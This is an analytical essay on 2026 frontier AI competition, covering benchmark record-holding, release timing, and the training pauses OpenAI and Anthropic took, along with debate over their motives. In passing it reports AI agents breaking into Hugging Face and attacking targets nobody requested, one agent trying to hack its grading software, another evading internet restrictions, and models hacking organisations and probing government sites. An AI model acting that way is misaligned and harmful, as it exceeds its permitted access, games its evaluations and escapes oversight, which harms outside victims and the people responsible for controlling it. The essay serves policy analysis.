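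Epoch AI has tracked which model scores highest on its Capabilities Index, a combination of more than 50 tests. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, set new records and held them for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times and concludes that competition has become much fiercer.

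OpenAI often beat its own record, so "changing hands" is an overstatement. Its o1 replaced its o1-mini, GPT-5 replaced o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro then replaced GPT-5. By the scores in Epoch's table, OpenAI models held the record from June 10, 2025 to June 2026, except for the 23 days between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. A company that releases improved models more often will shorten the median even if no rival catches it.

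The margins between leading models are also small. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 153.8 to 153.4, and each score is uncertain by several points. In Epoch's table, GPT-5.5 Pro is 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, but ProPakistani reported an Epoch ranking with Fable 5 ahead by one point. Epoch counts any increase as a new record and says several of the leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

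The most striking coincidence in the table is February 5, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Both beat the previous record, and they scored within 0.3 points of each other. But when companies release so many models, releases often fall on or near the same day by chance. If five developers each release six models a year on random days, there are 360 pairs of releases by different developers. On average, one pair a year will fall on the same day, and the chance of at least one such pair is about 63%. About seven pairs will fall within three days of each other.

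Six releases a year is a realistic figure for the busiest companies. Epoch lists five Claude models between February and early June 2026. It also lists same-day releases that were probably unrelated, such as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max on May 19.

Shared causes would bring release dates closer together than chance alone would. Developers buy similar chips from the same few suppliers, so new generations of hardware reach several of them at about the same time. Methods also spread between companies. After OpenAI showed in 2024 that reinforcement learning could produce much better reasoning, its rivals built their own reasoning models within months. Companies also like to launch products around conferences, and OpenAI's developer conference was on September 29, 2026, in the middle of that autumn's first cluster. Two companies could therefore release models in the same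 week without either having changed its plans.

In the simplest theoretical models of preemption, one company moves well before the other, so preemption doesn't predict clusters of releases. Companies holding finished models in reserve would explain the clusters better. A company that releases such a model the same afternoon a rival launches has responded to the rival, but it has skipped no tests and moved the date by perhaps a few days. The response matters for safety only if the company would otherwise have spent more time on the model.

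Researchers could test whether rivals cause early releases by comparing a company's internal launch calendars with its actual release dates. Suppose its models usually come out two weeks late, but one week early when a rival has just launched a model unexpectedly. The surprise then brings a release forward by about three weeks. The calendar would have to date from before the rival's launch, because people tend to find reasons for their decisions afterward. With enough surprise launches, researchers could also check whether close rivals have a larger effect than distant ones, as preemption predicts.

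They would also need a record of which safety tests the company planned and which it completed, because a model can be released three weeks early without skipping any tests if the engineers worked weekends. An embedded evaluator could keep both records without publishing the release dates in advance.

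## What happened when AI developers paused training?

A company that withholds a finished model can still use it internally and release it later. Pausing training helps rivals more, because it also delays later models. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing example, a developer that holds back while its rival races earns 40% less than it would by racing too. Many people in the industry conclude that stopping alone would hurt a developer too much. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training twice without waiting for a competitor to do the same, which is a rough test of that belief.

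### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Amodei later described them as a swarm that went after targets nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the software that graded its performance. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its AI was responsible, according to KTVU.

OpenAI disclosed on August 18 that it had then paused deployment-focused RL training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned RL run until August 28, the company wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra within a week of restarting that run, so the pause can't have delayed its products for long.

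The September pause was broader. On September 20, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. By September 25 it had said it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference with tool use means letting a trained model act through other software. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to OpenAI's agents probing US government websites over the summer. The chatbot query and the probing may both have contributed.

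OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It is unclear when that happened. Meanwhile, the company kept selling its already released models and launched GPT-6.1 Sol at about the same time.

Two months later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The claim is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check it, and a company has reason to emphasise how much its caution set it back.

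OpenAI twice paused training on its own, but it did so after its models had misbehaved, when continuing could have led to another break-in and then to lawsuits or lost customers. A company with no concern for outsiders might have done the same. The pauses are strong evidence that competition doesn't make stopping impossible, but much weaker evidence that a developer will give up an advantage to protect other people.

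### Anthropic's pauses in summer and winter

KTVU reported that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on July 30 that its models had hacked three organisations. At the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks that a model practises on, along with the software needed to attempt them.

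Anthropic could keep training on less risky tasks, and it evidently did. METR found that the company had finished training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

In its second pause, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November to January. Amodei explained that the company had decided to "require a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the pause if its safety work has not progressed far enough by January.

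Some of that work needs to come before pretraining. Mathur reports that Anthropic built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, and checking, before it uses major algorithm changes in training, whether they would make a model harder to monitor. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to such projects, including some of its senior technical team leaders.

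Anthropic did not stop its other research and development. It waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones, but, as Tech Trenches points out, the wait doesn't apply to work on alignment, security and safety.

| Pause | What stopped | Reason given | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Deployment-focused RL for its latest models, and its largest planned RL run | The Hugging Face attack | After two weeks for the first; August 28 for the second |
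| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments and external cybersecurity evaluations | Improving alignment and security | After several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent evaded internet restrictions, or agents probed government sites | Unclear |
| Anthropic, winter | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment | January 2027 at the earliest |

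Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that the pause will last until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse. This pause could cost Anthropic more than the late start to pretraining. *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* (Yeni Şafak) reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in the quarter before its prospectus came from models less than six months old. A company in that position can't go long without a new product. But Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, so a short pause would cost it less than usual.

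### Did any rival wait too?

By early December, no other developer appears to have announced a matching delay. Rivals had had only a few days to respond to Amodei's essay, but they could have learned of Anthropic's delay from its October 26 prospectus. Anthropic wrote there that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect its model weights from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

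Google released its four Gemini 4 models during those weeks. Freedom Bunker reports that Google said Neon, which it released on November 18, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps build better AI. Google probably gained ground while two competitors were holding back, but it must have trained most of these models before Anthropic's delay began, so they aren't a response to it.

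Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He also noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Speaking for SpaceXAI, Musk supported Amodei's September call, but the company doesn't seem to have announced its own pause.

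Chinese developers don't seem to have announced a pause either, and they were competing hard on price. Moonshot priced its Kimi K3.1 Pro model at half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, according to Yeni Şafak. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, although Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending. Customers can switch quickly for some kinds of work, which makes it riskier for a company to fall behind.

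Only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have paused large parts of their training in the autumn, though another developer could have delayed a training run without saying so. The two companies paused at different times and for different lengths. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley estimated that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about six weeks, similar to Anthropic's delay. If he is right, the companies lost similar amounts of time without agreeing to, and Anthropic lost less ground to OpenAI than a six-week delay suggests.

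### What the companies said about one another

Both companies say they can't do more alone, partly because of their rivals. Employees of frontier AI companies had already made a similar case. In July, senior employees wrote about the competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and Amodei's September essay links to the employees' open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

In his September essay, Amodei largely accepted that argument. He proposed three steps, and Anthropic would take only the first on its own. It would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. The third was an international agreement. He wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

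Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus the same way in October, concluding that, apart from the evaluators, the company would not pace itself unless the whole industry did. But the prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic had already delayed a pretraining run by itself. His conclusion and the disclosure could both be true if Anthropic is willing to accept a one-off delay, but not to commit to a slower rate of progress, on its own.

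In his November essay, Amodei was more optimistic about influencing rivals. He argued that good practices spread through what he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this. He acknowledged that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

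The race models don't include this way for restraint to spread, because in them a rival responds only to a developer's progress or its threats. It depends on skilled staff being scarce and caring about safety. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* provides some evidence for it, reporting that Altman quickly endorsed Amodei's proposal to let independent evaluators in. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than postponing its next model, so this doesn't show whether postponements would spread too.

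In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also lead the race to the top, and that it encourages rivals to join both races. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place. He also suspects that some candidates praise a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

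Amodei still rejects a full stop, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In Dearnaley's example of the reasoning, AI development has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic does it quickly and a 60% chance if another developer does, so Anthropic stopping alone would lower the chance by 20 percentage points. The argument works only if Anthropic is safer than whoever would replace it, and, as Tan observed, every developer can believe that about itself.

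In a November statement, OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit. It proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, and said every frontier developer should be willing not to build superintelligence if doing so would mean giving up human control.

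OpenAI also decided to publish its progress on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. Over time, rivals could use them to see whether OpenAI's progress had slowed. A close rival could also see exactly how much it needed to improve to catch up, and in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, that kind of openness can make two evenly matched developers less careful.

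### How much progress is six weeks worth?

Amodei compares the six-week delay with the few months that usually separate American developers. How much a developer can achieve in that time also matters. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29.

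Their central estimate was that Anthropic's pace had doubled relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. They thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's index of test scores, the increase since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The table uses METR's range to show what would happen if Anthropic stopped all capabilities work for six weeks in a year, which is far more than it has done.

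| Current speed, relative to 2024–25 | Six weeks' progress now would once have taken | Progress in a year that includes a six-week stop, in years at the old speed | Weeks of stopping needed to return to the old speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 8 weeks | 1.2 | 12 |
| 2 times | 12 weeks | 1.8 | 26 |
| 3 times | 18 weeks | 2.7 | 35 |

Even a complete stop of six weeks would therefore leave Anthropic moving faster over the year than it used to. If METR's central estimate is right, the company would have to stop for half the year to return to its earlier pace. But a rival that has also sped up could gain more ground in six weeks than it once could. METR examined only Anthropic, so its estimate doesn't show whether Google or OpenAI has sped up too.

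The postponement also leaves the main source of the acceleration in place. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, and attributed roughly 80% of it to the use of AI. Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants, and they can keep doing so while the pretraining run is postponed. Keeping up the same rate of improvement may eventually require a new base model, but probably not within six weeks.

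METR's estimate is uncertain for other reasons too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair concern, but the removal means outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

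Lifland estimated a much shorter delay. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. If the true figure is close to that, Anthropic has given up very little of its lead.

Lifland expects the 14-day rule to matter more if Anthropic keeps it as AI takes over more of its research. He estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their estimate isn't independent of Lifland's, since both use the AI Futures Project's model.

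A 14-day wait can delay research by more than 14 days in total because it applies to each new model. Suppose each model makes research 25% faster than the last. In the 14 days Anthropic waits to use a new model, it does work that would have taken 11.2 days with that model, so it loses 2.8 days. Over ten models, it would lose 28 days. The loss per model is small because the company can still use the previous model, which is nearly as good.

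Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, much less than the extra "year or two" for safety work that Amodei hoped for in September.

But the estimate of two or three days leaves out another possible benefit of the postponement. Six more weeks of security work before pretraining could make the new model's weights much harder to steal, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

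### Why did Anthropic wait?

Anthropic may have chosen the delay as a *costly signal*, an action that sacrifices so much that a company wouldn't take it unless it meant what it said. Dearnaley favours this interpretation and gives most weight to the transfer of researchers from capabilities to safety. That seems right, since skilled staff are harder to spare than chips. Jacob Young, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, adds that Anthropic would find it hard to fake such a publicly announced pause, because an employee would probably expose it.

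A developer can pause sincerely and still lose little by it. A commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. METR found that the company had completed three training runs by October, which makes this more plausible, because Anthropic may have had plenty of work to do on those models. But the finding doesn't prove it, since Anthropic said it had originally planned to start the next run in November.

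Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin. METR's investigation ended before the delay was due to start, so METR can't confirm it. The embedded evaluators Anthropic has since brought in could, but they would need to know when pretraining began and what the company did with its chips until then.

Anthropic may also have thought its lead was safe. Dearnaley believes that Anthropic and OpenAI have made it harder for Chinese companies to *distil* their models (train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one), and that the Chinese companies have started to fall behind. But Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by Epoch AI that open models, many of them Chinese, trail closed ones by only about four months, of which six weeks is about a third.

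The year's accidents probably made Amodei more cautious, although he denied that an incident caused the delay. In September he had named the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to build better AI as the two developments that convinced him to slow down. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. Tan predicted that a smaller disaster would not stop a race unless governments changed the incentives. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to pause and seems to have influenced Anthropic, but neither company left the race.

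Tech Trenches gives a more cynical explanation. Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors in October as a business risk, listed its shares on November 19, and then presented the delay to the public as responsible. Anthropic was also asking for a law that rich companies could afford to follow more easily than small ones. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, similarly complained that established developers would end up writing the rules.

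The timing is weak evidence because Anthropic launches products and raises money so often that almost anything it says about safety will come close to one or the other. Its earlier disclosure also makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, as Tech Trenches accepts. It would have been odd for Anthropic to invent a delay to attract investors and then describe it to them mainly as a risk to revenue. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down how much the company was willing to give up for safety.

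Evidence about the legislation is mixed. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei argued in his November essay that states should generally be free to go further than federal law. This difference is a good reason to judge Anthropic by the bills it supports as well as its essays. But such a lenient draft is some evidence against the idea that the company wanted strict rules to hold back smaller rivals.

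The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, closing at $106.45. We can't infer from this what investors thought of the delay, because they could already have read about it in the prospectus. Tech Trenches also says that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the end of that day, which would have required some funds to buy it.

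Anthropic probably wanted the extra security and could get it with little harm to its business, since it had new models on sale, others still in development, and a close rival that had also recently lost time. Even a strongly competitive developer can accept a delay like this. The delay contradicts the claim that no developer will ever slow down alone, but not the more moderate claim that a developer won't do so when it has a lot to lose.

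Anthropic's actions in January will be better evidence of its motives. If it has finished the security work and starts on schedule, that will fit almost any of these motives. If a rival releases a much better model in the meantime and Anthropic still extends the delay because its safeguards aren't ready, it will be much harder to argue that Anthropic waited only because it had little to lose by waiting.
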